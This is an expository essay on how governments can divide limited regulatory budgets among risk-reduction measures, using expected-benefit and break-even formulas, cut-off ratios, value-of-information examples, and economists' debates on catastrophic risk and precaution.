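# Limited regulatory resources and the cost-effectiveness of measures against technological risk

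## Why governments must choose which risks to reduce

Risk regulation is meant to make harm from products, workplaces and technologies rarer or less severe. It covers factory machinery, drinking water, medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In each of these fields a government could do more, such as setting a stricter standard or requiring another round of tests before a product goes on sale. It cannot do so everywhere, because each measure uses money, staff and public patience that other measures also need. Officials therefore choose, deliberately or not, which risks to reduce.

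Ranking risks only by their likelihood or potential damage leaves out whether anyone can do much about them. A government may be able to do little about a likely risk but have a cheap remedy for an unlikely one. Comparing the two takes a few definitions and some multiplication, and the result can be counterintuitive.

### What is scarce

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces safety rules for American workplaces, has enough staff to inspect only a small fraction of them each year. According to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the agency has $629.3 million and 1,639 staff in fiscal year 2026, of whom 48 write standards and 1,176 work in enforcement. It made 30,283 inspections in 2025 and planned 20,855 for 2026. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the trade-union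 federation AFL-CIO counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, and calculated that federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace under its jurisdiction once. The AFL-CIO has an interest in a dramatic number, but OSHA's own figures also suggest that inspections reach few workplaces, since at the 2025 rate the agency would make about three million inspections in a century.

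OSHA can choose the sites for only a minority of its inspections. It expects 70 to 80 percent of its 2027 inspections to follow from events such as complaints, deaths and severe injuries. That leaves about 4,400 to 6,600 of the 22,040 planned inspections for sites the agency picks itself.

OSHA is slow to write rules partly because it must support each new standard with analyses that identify the risk, show that the standard would address it, and show that industry has the technology and money to comply. Some standards also go through scientific peer review and a panel on small businesses. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, lists personnel, political capital and financing as the resources an agency must ration, and notes that courts' procedural demands take up much of a limited rulemaking budget. Livermore also notes that agencies set their agendas without any formal cost-benefit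 test.

Legislators, like regulators, have limited time. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, wrote that health and safety bills come from separate congressional subcommittees, each "competing for political time and attention" and each inclined to give priority to the problem it has studied. Williams, in a review of the book, quotes the passage as part of Breyer's explanation for why American rules vary so much in strictness.

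Most of the cost of a rule falls outside the regulator's budget. Firms pay it when they fit filters or run tests, and they pass some of it on to customers. In a review of 107 major federal rules from the ten years to September 2002, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2003) estimated annual costs of $36 billion to $42 billion and annual benefits of $146 billion to $230 billion. A handful of clean-air rules accounted for most of the benefits, so the overall figures are little help in judging any one of the other rules.

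Delaying a useful technology also does harm, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year. If a regulator takes three months longer than necessary to approve it, about 250 people die who would have lived. The same reasoning applies to a safer car or an AI system that speeds up medical research. If the extra three months of testing expose a fatal defect, the delay may prevent far more harm than it causes. In either case, regulators should count the lost benefits, because omitting them makes precautions look more cost-effective than they are.

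### Opportunity cost and the last 10 percent

The opportunity cost of a measure is the benefit of the best alternative use of the same resources. When an inspector spends a week at a well-run factory, the agency pays a week's wages, but the real loss is the chance to find problems at a worse-run factory.

Breyer thought regulators were prone to ignore this. His main example was *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc* (1990), a case from his own court, the First Circuit, about a toxic waste dump in southern New Hampshire. After ten years of effort and a forty-thousand-page record, most of the site was clean and all but one of the private parties had settled. The remaining party was contesting the $9.3 million cost of burning soil that still held small, highly diluted amounts of industrial chemicals. Burning it would raise the number of days a year on which children could eat a little of the soil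 without significant harm from 70 to 245. Breyer objected that the site was a swamp where no children played and nobody seemed likely to build. At least half of the volatile chemicals would also have evaporated by 2000. He called this the problem of "the last 10 percent".

The last part of a risk tends to cost the most to remove because people sensibly take the cheap and effective steps first. At a waste dump, for example, once the concentrated poison is gone, each further truckload of soil contains less of it but costs just as much to burn. Christopher DeMuth, who later oversaw regulation at OMB under President Reagan, argued in 1980 that regulators who fear a conspicuous disaster will demand the removal of, say, 95 percent of a risk when removing 90 percent would cost half as much (quoted in Zubler 1994, a book note on *Breaking the Vicious Circle*). On those figures, the last five percentage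 points cost as much as the first ninety, or eighteen times as much per point.

This tendency has exceptions. For example, banning a chemical outright can cost less than filtering out most of it if a good substitute exists.

Flatt, in another review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, also criticized Breyer's example, pointing out that all children swallow some soil from their hands and food, and that they tend to play in the same spot whenever the weather allows. In New England that is much closer to 245 days a year than to 70. Southern New Hampshire is fairly densely populated, and a swamp may attract children. Flatt also complained that Breyer generalized too easily from a vivid anecdote to the whole regulatory system. Both criticisms are fair, but the first changes only the estimate of how likely children are to play at the site. If Flatt is right about that, the $9.3 million bought more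 safety than Breyer allowed, but whether it bought more than the same sum would have bought elsewhere remains an open question.

The $9.3 million would have come from a private company, and if the company had kept it, nothing would have directed the money to a better safety measure. But the government could have assigned the lawyers and scientists who spent years on this work to another hazard, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. A 1990 study by scientific advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that experts ranked radon high among risks while the public hardly worried about it. When critics argue that a strict rule takes resources away from more useful ones, it therefore matters whether they mean the regulator's resources or somebody else's.

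### The terms of the comparison

Five quantities are enough to compare most measures. The probability that a harm occurs in a given period is *p*, and the size of the loss if it does is *L*. Multiplied together they give the expected loss, p × L, which is what the risk costs on average if nobody acts. The risk reduction, *r*, is the share of that expected loss that a measure removes if it works. The probability of success, *s*, is the chance that the government adopts the measure, enforces it and gets the intended effect. The cost, *C*, includes everything described above, from inspectors' salaries to the benefits of a delayed product. Then:

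Expected benefit = p × L × r × s

An analysis has to count a measure's costs and benefits over the same period. If a measure has a one-time cost of $20 million and protects people for ten years, its benefit is the total over those ten years, with later years usually discounted.

People tend to argue about *p* and *L* and take *r* and *s* for granted, although *r* can even be negative. In a case Williams takes from Breyer's book, the EPA proposed rules on sewage sludge that it expected to save one life every five years. It had overlooked that the rules would lead to more burning of waste, and the fumes would have killed two people a year, ten times as many as the rules were expected to save. A strict law may also have a low *s* because nobody has the staff to enforce it.

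Cost-effectiveness is the amount of risk removed per unit of cost. Regulators can use it to rank measures with benefits in any unit, as long as the unit is the same for all of them. For example, they can compare deaths prevented per million dollars. Cost-benefit analysis assesses whether a measure is worth doing at all, so it needs benefits and costs in the same unit, normally money. A 1993 order by President Clinton has required American federal agencies to carry out such assessments for their major rules, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

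Expressing deaths in money requires the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a hazard, and each would pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. This is the current American figure for transport. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in an update effective from March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The term causes a lot of avoidable offence, since the figure does not imply that anyone would agree to die for that amount. Zubler points out that a person facing near-certain death would accept no sum at all, whereas people accept small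 risks for money or convenience whenever they drive a little too fast. He argues that different sizes and kinds of risk therefore call for different values.

A value derived from small everyday risks may be far too low when the formula is applied to catastrophic risks, meaning risks of loss on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Livermore observes that adding up the statistical lives of everyone now alive would leave out all the people who could never be born. The formula also faces a political difficulty. In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the money value of the lives its rules save by cutting two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates were too uncertain. A rule whose main benefit is fewer deaths then shows little monetary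 benefit to weigh against its costs, though an analyst could still rank such rules by deaths prevented per dollar.

### Two risks compared

Suppose a government has $20 million to spend and faces two risks, either of which would cause a loss of $10 billion. Risk A has a 10 percent chance of happening, and risk B has a 1 percent chance over the same period. The only measure against A has a 50 percent chance of working and would remove 2 percent of the expected loss if it did. The measure against B has an 80 percent chance of working and would remove 60 percent. Each measure costs the full $20 million.

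| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Loss (L) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Risk reduction (r) | 2% | 60% |
| Probability of success (s) | 50% | 80% |
| Expected benefit (p × L × r × s) | $10 million | $48 million |
| Cost (C) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected benefit per dollar | $0.50 | $2.40 |
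| Break-even probability | 20% | about 0.4% |

Risk A is ten times as likely as Risk B, and its expected loss is ten times as large, but the money does nearly five times as much good against B. The measure against A would not be worthwhile even without this comparison, since it would cost $20 million to prevent an expected $10 million of loss. Even if it were certain to succeed, it would only just recover its cost.

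A is still by far the bigger problem, which is a good reason to look for a better way of dealing with it. If researchers found a measure that removed 10 percent of the risk, with the same 50 percent chance of working and the same price, the expected benefit would be $50 million and A would move ahead of B. Cutting the price of the existing measure to $4 million would also put A ahead, with a return of $2.50 per dollar.

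The last row of the table is there because *p* is often the number people know least about, especially for a technology too new to have an accident record. The break-even probability is the lowest probability of harm at which a measure pays for itself:

Break-even probability = C / (L × r × s)

For A, the threshold is $20 million divided by $100 million, or 20 percent. For B, it is $20 million divided by $4.8 billion, about 0.4 percent, or 1 in 240. A government then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, without estimating it precisely. If experts' estimates for B range from 0.5 to 5 percent, the measure is worth its cost on every estimate, so the government can decide without settling which expert is right. The same method works when the unknown number is the value of a benefit rather than its probability. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022)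 presents it as a way for analysts to help with benefits that economists do not yet know how to value, while the President and his appointees make the final judgement.

The method depends heavily on *r* and *s*. If the measure against B had an 8 percent chance of working instead of 80 percent, its break-even probability would rise to about 4 percent, and the same experts would disagree again. An official who wants a measure to pass can make it do so as easily by being optimistic about enforcement as by exaggerating the danger.

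### A budget that is finite but not fixed

The example treats the $20 million as fixed, as a regulator more or less must in any one year. Over several years, however, the budget can change. Congress gave OSHA $552.8 million in 2017 and $632.3 million in 2023, not adjusted for inflation. It rejected a request for $738.7 million for 2024, but for 2026 it granted $629.3 million when the administration had asked for only $582.4 million. A regulator's capacity also depends on more than money. Between 2023 and 2026, OSHA's funding hardly changed, but its staff fell by a fifth, from 2,069 to 1,639.

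Governments can enlarge a budget through taxes, borrowing or fees on the companies they regulate, all of which have costs. A tax takes a dollar from someone who had another use for it and discourages some of the work or investment it falls on, so a dollar of revenue costs the country somewhat more than a dollar. The measure against B would be worth funding with new revenue as long as raising each dollar cost the country less than $2.40, but the measure against A would not be worth its cost even if the government already had the money.

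## How to divide a limited budget among possible measures

The comparison between risks A and B involved one measure for each risk and enough money for only one measure. Most agencies have dozens of possible measures and can spend more or less on many of them. A food safety agency, for instance, has to decide how many restaurants to inspect each year, and every extra inspection uses money that could go to other measures.

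### The last dollar

Write x₁ for the amount an agency spends on its first measure, x₂ for the amount it spends on its second, and so on. Write B₁(x₁), B₂(x₂) and so on for the expected benefits those amounts buy. The agency wants to maximize

B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + … + Bₙ(xₙ)

while keeping x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ within its budget.

Suppose the agency's last dollar on restaurant inspections prevents $3 of harm and its last dollar on testing toys prevents $1. Moving a dollar from toys to restaurants then gains $2. Further transfers gain less and less, because inspectors start with the dirtiest kitchens and the toy laboratory drops its least useful tests first. Transfers stop paying when the last dollar prevents the same amount of harm in both programs. In calculus terms, every measure that gets some money has the same marginal benefit, λ:

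B₁′(x₁) = B₂′(x₂) = … = λ

A measure gets nothing if even its first dollar would buy less than λ.

This rule depends on diminishing returns, which are common, as Breyer's waste dump illustrated. But some measures do little until they reach a certain size. A campaign to wipe out an invasive insect may achieve nothing lasting if the money runs out while a tenth of the insects are still alive. An agency could run two such campaigns with equal marginal returns and finish neither, when it would have done better to complete one and abandon the other.

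Agencies usually know the average return on a program much better than the return on its last dollar. In *Resource Allocation*, a chapter on protecting countries against foreign pests and diseases, Bland, Li and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that Australia's biosecurity system would cost A$10 billion over 50 years and cut the damage from A$672 billion to A$347 billion. That average return of more than 30 to 1 does not show what an eleventh billion would achieve. Inspectors already open the shipping containers most likely to carry insects, and each additional container costs as much to inspect but is less likely to contain any.

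An example from the same chapter shows the error of ranking projects by average return. Project C costs one unit of money and yields 5 units of benefit. Project D costs two and yields 7, of which 6 come from the first unit spent. Project E costs seven and yields 8, of which 7 come from the first. C has the highest average return at 5, followed by D at 3.5 and E at 1.1. An agency with three units to spend that follows this ranking will fund C and D, for a benefit of 12. If it funds only the first unit of each project, it gets 18.

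This often takes more information than agencies have, although a few rough blocks of spending will do if the whole curve can't be drawn. Many agencies don't try it. Bland and colleagues report that Australia's national biosecurity agency typically repeats the previous years' allocations, and that Florida's environmental agency used to split program funds equally.

### The cut-off ratio

The problem is simpler when each dollar spent on a project buys as much as the one before, until the project is complete. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, consider an agency with a budget of 70 and five projects that it can fund in whole or in part. The agency divides each project's net benefit by the amount of the budget the project uses, then funds the projects in order from the highest ratio down until the money runs out.

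| Project | Budget used if complete | Net benefit if complete | Ratio | Share the agency funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | All |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | All |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 2.0 | Two-thirds |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | None |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | None |

The total net benefit is 180, the most that a budget of 70 can achieve. The money runs out partway through project 2, whose ratio of 2.0 is therefore the critical ratio, or cut-off. This ratio is also the shadow price of the budget, which is the benefit from one more unit of money. With a budget of 71, the agency could complete another thirtieth of project 2 and gain 2.

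All five projects have positive net benefits, so each would pass a cost-benefit test. But that test only compares a project with doing nothing. The agency is still right to reject two of them and scale back another, because with a limited budget it needs measures that are better than the next-best use of the money. Once the head of the agency roughly knows the cut-off, each office can apply it without knowing what the others are considering. If the offices together approve more than the budget allows, the cut-off was too low.

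Because agencies can run short of more than money, Weinstein and Zeckhauser extend their method to several scarce resources, each with its own shadow price. OSHA has recently lost staff while its budget stayed nearly constant, which suggests that inspectors' time has become scarcer relative to money. A measure that is cheap in dollars but needs many site visits would then rank lower.

The agency must also decide which costs belong in the ratio's denominator. Bland and colleagues advise agencies to include only what comes out of the fund they are dividing, and to subtract other people's costs from the benefits and add their savings. A rule that costs the agency little and industry a lot then has a small denominator, but its numerator is smaller too. If the agency left out industry's costs altogether, it would favor rules that make other people pay.

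### When a ranked list goes wrong

Many organizations rank hazards by probability times impact and address the highest-ranked first. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested such formulas in simulations against the best possible choice of measures. For the same money, the formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60 percent of the risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent, except with the smallest budgets. Cox assumed that probabilities and impacts were independent and that measures did not affect one another. These simple conditions favored the formulas, so the formulas could do worse in practice. Bland and colleagues describe a similar exercise with 50 imaginary invasions by foreign plants. Ranking by benefit per dollar, with the chance of successful eradication included, produced 25 percent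 more benefit for the same money than ranking by how dangerous the plants were.

Ranking by ratio can leave part of the budget unspent, which explains the exception for small budgets. Suppose an agency has 100 to spend and must fund each measure completely or not at all. X costs 60 and yields 180, Y costs 50 and yields 140, and Z costs 50 and yields 130. Their ratios are 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. An agency that works down the list buys X, which yields 180, and has 40 left, too little for either of the others. Buying Y and Z instead would have yielded 270.

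Mathematicians call choosing the best set of measures within a limited budget the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack. Anyone can check every combination of three measures, but 30 measures have about a billion combinations. A computer can usually find the best one without trying them all.

Ranking by ratio loses at most the leftover money times the ratio of the first measure that didn't fit. Here that limit is 40 × 2.8, or 112, and the actual loss is 90. If the same 40 were left over from a budget of 10,000, the loss would hardly matter. Ranking by ratio therefore works well for an agency with many small measures and badly for one that can afford only two or three. Such an agency should also ask whether its budget could be increased slightly. With 110 it could buy both X and Y, for a total benefit of 320, which is 50 more than the best it can do with 100.

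A ranked list also misleads when two entries are versions of the same measure. Suppose a light version of a rule costs 10 and yields 50, and a strict version costs 30 and yields 90. Their ratios are 5 and 3, so both pass a cut-off of 2.5. But the agency can adopt only one, and the strict version yields an extra 40 for an extra 20. That ratio of 2 is below the cut-off, so the agency should adopt the light version and spend the 20 elsewhere. Choosing by net benefit would favor the strict version, but Bland and colleagues recommend that method only when all the options are mutually exclusive. They advise calculating the best combination of all the measures when unrelated ones compete for the same budget, as they do here.

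### Measures that affect one another

The benefit of a measure usually depends on what else the agency funds against the same risk, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. If two measures each halve a risk independently, together they remove 75 percent of it, because the second halves only the risk that remains after the first. Suppose the expected loss is $60 million and each measure costs $20 million. Either one alone prevents $30 million of loss, so an analyst who assessed them separately would recommend both. But adding the second prevents only another $15 million, which is less than it costs.

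Some measures are worth more together than apart. A team that analyzes accident reports and a rule that makes companies file them each achieve little without the other. An agency that scored the two separately might reject both. It has to assess them as a package and compare that package with its other options.

Measures can also be linked because they might fail for the same reason. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that priority lists give poor results when the uncertain effects of different measures are correlated, and that agencies should choose a portfolio instead, as an investor does. Suppose two measures each have a 50 percent chance of eliminating a risk, but both depend on the same court ruling. Funding both still gives only a 50 percent chance, since they succeed or fail together. Replacing one of them with a third measure that has a 40 percent chance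 and does not depend on the court raises the chance that at least one works to 70 percent, even though the third measure would come last on a list ranked by individual chance of success.

Risks can also interact. If any one of several catastrophes would end humanity, its overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving all of them, which for independent risks is the product of the separate chances. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two threats with survival chances of 4 percent and 40 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent makes overall survival 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 percent makes it only 3.2 percent, although the second increase is eight times as large in percentage points. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They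 tended to spread the money too evenly and give too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

The survival chances in that example are far lower than most people would give for any real threat. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of surviving each risk. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement in the first is worth only about 10 percent more than an equal improvement in the second. An agency can therefore usually add up the reductions in risk. The tendency to spread money evenly matters more in practice, since a committee that wants to keep every department happy will do the same.

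### Side effects

A measure that reduces one risk may increase another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, in their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995), called the first the target risk and the second the countervailing risk. In the sewage sludge case the countervailing risk was ten times the target risk, but even a much smaller one can turn a worthwhile measure into a bad one. The analyst should subtract it:

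Net expected benefit = (p × L × r × s) − expected loss from new risks

A measure that reduces one risk may create another that falls on different people. If a factory burns a chemical instead of discharging it into a river, risk shifts from people downstream to people downwind. Total risk might still be lower, but the people downwind could reasonably ask why they should bear the new risk.

Almost any measure has some conceivable side effect, so an analyst has to stop looking for them at some point. It is sensible to stop when the remaining effects are too small or too unlikely to change the decision. Opponents of a rule have a motive to invent countervailing risks and supporters to ignore them, so the evidence for a side effect should meet the same standard as the evidence for the main effect.

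Helpful side effects can reverse a ranking of measures. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) compares two measures against the global catastrophic risk (GCR) from asteroids and comets. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, and storing a year's food for all of humanity would cost $1.8 trillion. If impacts are the only danger considered, tracking reduces the annual probability of a global catastrophe about 20 times as much per dollar. But stored food would also help people survive the failed harvests after a nuclear war. When Barrett includes that danger, the stockpile becomes about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking.

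Barrett's inputs are very rough. The estimated share of each risk that the stockpile removes, for example, ranges from 10 to 90 percent. The reversal still illustrates a real difficulty for governments, because they assign different hazards to different agencies. A space agency would have no reason to look beyond the first comparison, so it would reject the stockpile.

### The chance that a measure works

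The probability of success, *s*, is the product of three chances: that the government adopts the measure, that the agency enforces it once adopted, and that companies then comply in a way that reduces the harm.

The measure against risk B had an *s* of 80 percent and an expected benefit of $48 million. Suppose a closer look suggests a 60 percent chance of adoption, a 70 percent chance of proper enforcement after that, and an 80 percent chance that companies then comply as intended. Each chance is better than even, but multiplying them gives an *s* of about 34 percent. The expected benefit falls to about $20.2 million, barely more than the $20 million cost.

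That calculation overstates the measure's expected cost, because nobody pays to comply with a measure the legislature rejects. Suppose $2 million goes on drafting and the other $18 million is due only after adoption. The expected cost is then $2 million plus 60 percent of $18 million, or $12.8 million, and the measure returns almost $1.60 per dollar. Analysts who discount the benefits for political risk but count the full cost will make ambitious measures look worse than they are.

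A failed measure can also increase the risk. Strict rules may drive dangerous work to uninspected contractors, or reassure people so much that they stop taking care. If the measure against B had a 10 percent chance of raising the risk by a fifth, its expected benefit would fall by another $2 million.

An agency can raise compliance with its existing rules by spending more on enforcement. Suppose a rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year if every company obeyed it, and half of them do. Raising compliance to 60 percent would prevent about another $10 million a year, or more if the companies that ignore the rule are also the most dangerous. A new rule is a better use of the same money only if it would prevent more harm than that. This comparison favors enforcement in agencies with many rules and few inspectors, although companies may respond strategically, for example by complying only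 when they expect an inspection.

If nobody can estimate *s*, the chance that a measure succeeds, analysts can calculate a break-even value for it, just as they can for the probability of harm. Bland and colleagues retell a hypothetical case in which Asian green mussels, which clog pipes and crowd out native species, arrive on a ship in Queensland. Surveying for the mussels and trying to eradicate them would cost $137,500, and success would prevent about $24.6 million of damage. If the damage is otherwise certain, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is above 0.6 percent.

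However, that threshold depends on a contestable figure, the $23.8 million of the damage that is harm to the environment. If the agency counts only costs such as extra fuel and cleaning, the benefit falls to about $794,000 and the break-even chance rises to 17 percent. Someone then has to judge whether the eradication would work.

### Buying information first

Sometimes the best first use of a limited budget is a study. Suppose a city has $20 million to deal with a contaminant in its drinking water. Filters on household taps would cost the full $20 million and prevent $50 million of harm, whatever the source. Replacing old pipes would cost the same and prevent $120 million of harm if the pipes are the source, but none if they aren't. Engineers put the chance that the pipes are the source at 40 percent, so replacing them has an expected benefit of $48 million. On current knowledge, the city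 should buy the filters.

A study that identified the source with certainty would let the city replace the pipes in the 40 percent of cases where that works and buy filters in the rest. The expected benefit would be 0.4 × $120 million plus 0.6 × $50 million, or $78 million, which is $28 million more than the city can expect without the study. Economists call this difference the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most the city should pay for the study.

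Real studies make mistakes. If this one is right 80 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that it will identify the pipes as the source of the problem, and a 73 percent chance that such a finding is correct. Replacing the pipes would then have an expected benefit of $87 million. If the study finds that the pipes are not the source, the city buys the filters. The average benefit across both outcomes is about $66 million, so the study is worth roughly $16 million despite its error rate.

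The city should weigh two losses against that. First, if the study costs $2 million and the city's cut-off ratio is 2, the money would have bought $4 million of benefit elsewhere. Second, people keep drinking the water during the study. If the benefits of either measure are spread over ten years, each year of delay loses $6 million or $7 million, depending on the measure. On these figures, the study is worth commissioning if it takes one year but not if it takes three.

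Information that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision. If new pipes could prevent at most $45 million of harm, the city would buy the filters whatever the engineers found. A study to settle the experts' disagreement about risk B would also have no value, since the measure against it was worth its cost on every estimate. Regulators often commission research on how dangerous something is when the decision depends on whether a remedy would work.

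Barrett applied this reasoning to asteroid tracking and food stockpiles, measuring benefits by the reduction in the probability of catastrophe to avoid putting a price on billions of lives. Barrett estimated that perfect information about the risks and the two measures would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. The first figure makes sense because the simulation gave a 20 percent chance that asteroid tracking was more cost-effective, even though the stockpile was better on average. The second is harder to accept because, without nuclear war, the stockpile had only a 0.1 percent chance of being more cost-effective, so research would almost never have changed the choice. Most of the $400 million probably comes from Barrett's formula, which allows research to have value even when the best measure stays the same. Under the usual definition, the information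 would be worth very little.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists face a similar problem with even less data, since they may be choosing between malaria, prison reform and AI safety. Many assess a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving created the method, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula. The charity's *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines importance, which it calls scale, as the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the present effort would solve. A problem is more neglected when less money or labor already goes into it.

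With these definitions, multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem would be worth $10 billion, the world spends $50 million a year on it, and another $50 million would solve 1 percent of it. The extra money would do $100 million of good, or $2 per dollar. In the notation for measures, importance corresponds to p × L, and the product of the other two factors corresponds to r × s / C.

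80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying. The charity considers a gap of three points or less a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is four or more, a hundredfold difference. Some of its scores suggest that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another, but the charity does not believe the differences are that large.

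The main criticism of the method is that its separate scores add little. Anyone who can estimate what doubling the effort would achieve, and what that would be worth, already has nearly everything needed to estimate the benefit of an extra dollar. Defenders reply that people find the parts easier to judge than the whole. Few researchers could say how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety, but many would be willing to guess what would happen if the field doubled in size. This is a fair defense of the method for a first look at a field, but it does not make the guesses more accurate.

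Neglectedness misleads most when people use it on its own as a sign of good opportunities. The usual argument is that returns diminish, so the first dollars in an empty field do more good than the next dollars in a crowded one. The online essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee this. If everyone with money had followed the marginal rule, the last dollar would do equal good in every funded field, and the crowded fields would simply be the ones with more good opportunities. Neglect is a useful sign only if other people have overlooked something or care about different things, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Addressing a hazard that regulators have ignored for decades may be a bargain, or they may have ignored it because they have no legal power over it and no remedy that works.

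The scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will look more pressing than global health, because malaria is an especially promising part of it, and that someone could define a favorite cause narrowly to move it up the list. Dividing the budget by measures avoids some of this, since a measure has a definite cost. The charity calls direct comparison sensible where good data and a common measure of benefit exist. It created its framework, which it thinks can apply to almost any problem, because direct comparison is extremely hard in many cases, such as political advocacy and original research. A regulator can usually make a direct comparison among rules it has already drafted, but when it is deciding which new technology its staff should study first, it may have little more than the three scores to go on.

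## What economic models say about catastrophes and advanced AI

The comparison of risks A and B assumed a loss of $10 billion. A nuclear war or an engineered epidemic could kill billions of people, so a small change in an uncertain probability changes the expected loss by trillions of dollars. Economists have long disagreed about whether expected-loss calculations are useful at that scale. Their early arguments were mostly about climate change, and the more recent ones are often about AI.

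### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman derived what he called the dismal theorem, which states that, under certain assumptions, the value today of one extra unit of future consumption is infinite.

The argument starts from the idea that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often write the value of an extra dollar of consumption as C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the consumption and 100 times as much to someone with a tenth. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

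The next step is to ask how much people today should give up so that people in the future have one more unit for certain. Write Y for the growth in consumption between now and then, measured in logarithms. The answer is

β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is a discount for the passage of time and E is the average over all possible futures. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, terrible outcomes become rarer faster than the extra unit becomes more valuable, so the average is finite.

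But nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from a limited record with few or no disasters. Weitzman showed that allowing for this uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a fat-tailed one, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off so slowly that the average is infinite.

Suppose, for example, that η is 2 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth. An extra unit of consumption in those futures is worth 100, 10,000 and a million times as much as it is today. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.1, 1 and 10. Each worse case is a tenth as likely but adds ten times as much to the total, so the total grows without limit as still worse cases are included. In Weitzman's version the probabilities fall even more slowly.

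Weitzman made the result finite by putting a floor under consumption, rather than concluding that society should spend everything it has. He related this floor to the value of a statistical life. But the answer then depends mainly on the height of the floor, and there is little evidence about where to set it.

Treating a catastrophe's loss as infinite doesn't help a regulator choose between measures. As the loss grows without limit, the break-even probability falls to zero, so every measure with any chance of helping passes the test. Measures against two such catastrophes would both have infinite expected benefits, even if one were a hundred times as likely to work. To rank them, an analyst has to cap the loss or compare the reductions in probability directly, as Barrett did with asteroids and food stockpiles.

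William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The formula for the value of consumption implies that a society would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of having nothing, and people do not behave like that. The tail also has to be very fat, and many plausible distributions are thin enough to give a finite answer. Finally, people can learn and change course. In simulations with his own climate model, a catastrophe occurred only when warming and its damage were both worse than expected and governments failed to respond.

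This last reply is more convincing for slow dangers than for fast ones. Governments can watch the climate for decades and tighten their policies. If an engineered virus or an AI system could do most of its damage in a few weeks, governments would have much less time to learn.

### Precaution

Some governments have tried to avoid the calculation by adopting a precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which countries agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective. Stronger versions require anyone proposing an activity to prove that it is safe.

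Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Keeping a drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. If a government may not do anything that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve nor ban the drug. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

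In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. If officials can estimate probabilities, they should base decisions on expected losses, with an extra margin for harms that are irreversible or would cause a society to break down. If they truly cannot, they may sometimes follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In both cases, they should consider the precaution's costs and any new risks it creates.

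Maximin is of limited use for choosing among measures. Suppose a government is considering a research program that would make human extinction less likely but could not rule it out. The worst outcome is extinction with or without the program, so maximin cannot determine whether to fund it. The government still has to estimate, even if only roughly, how much the program would reduce the probability of extinction.

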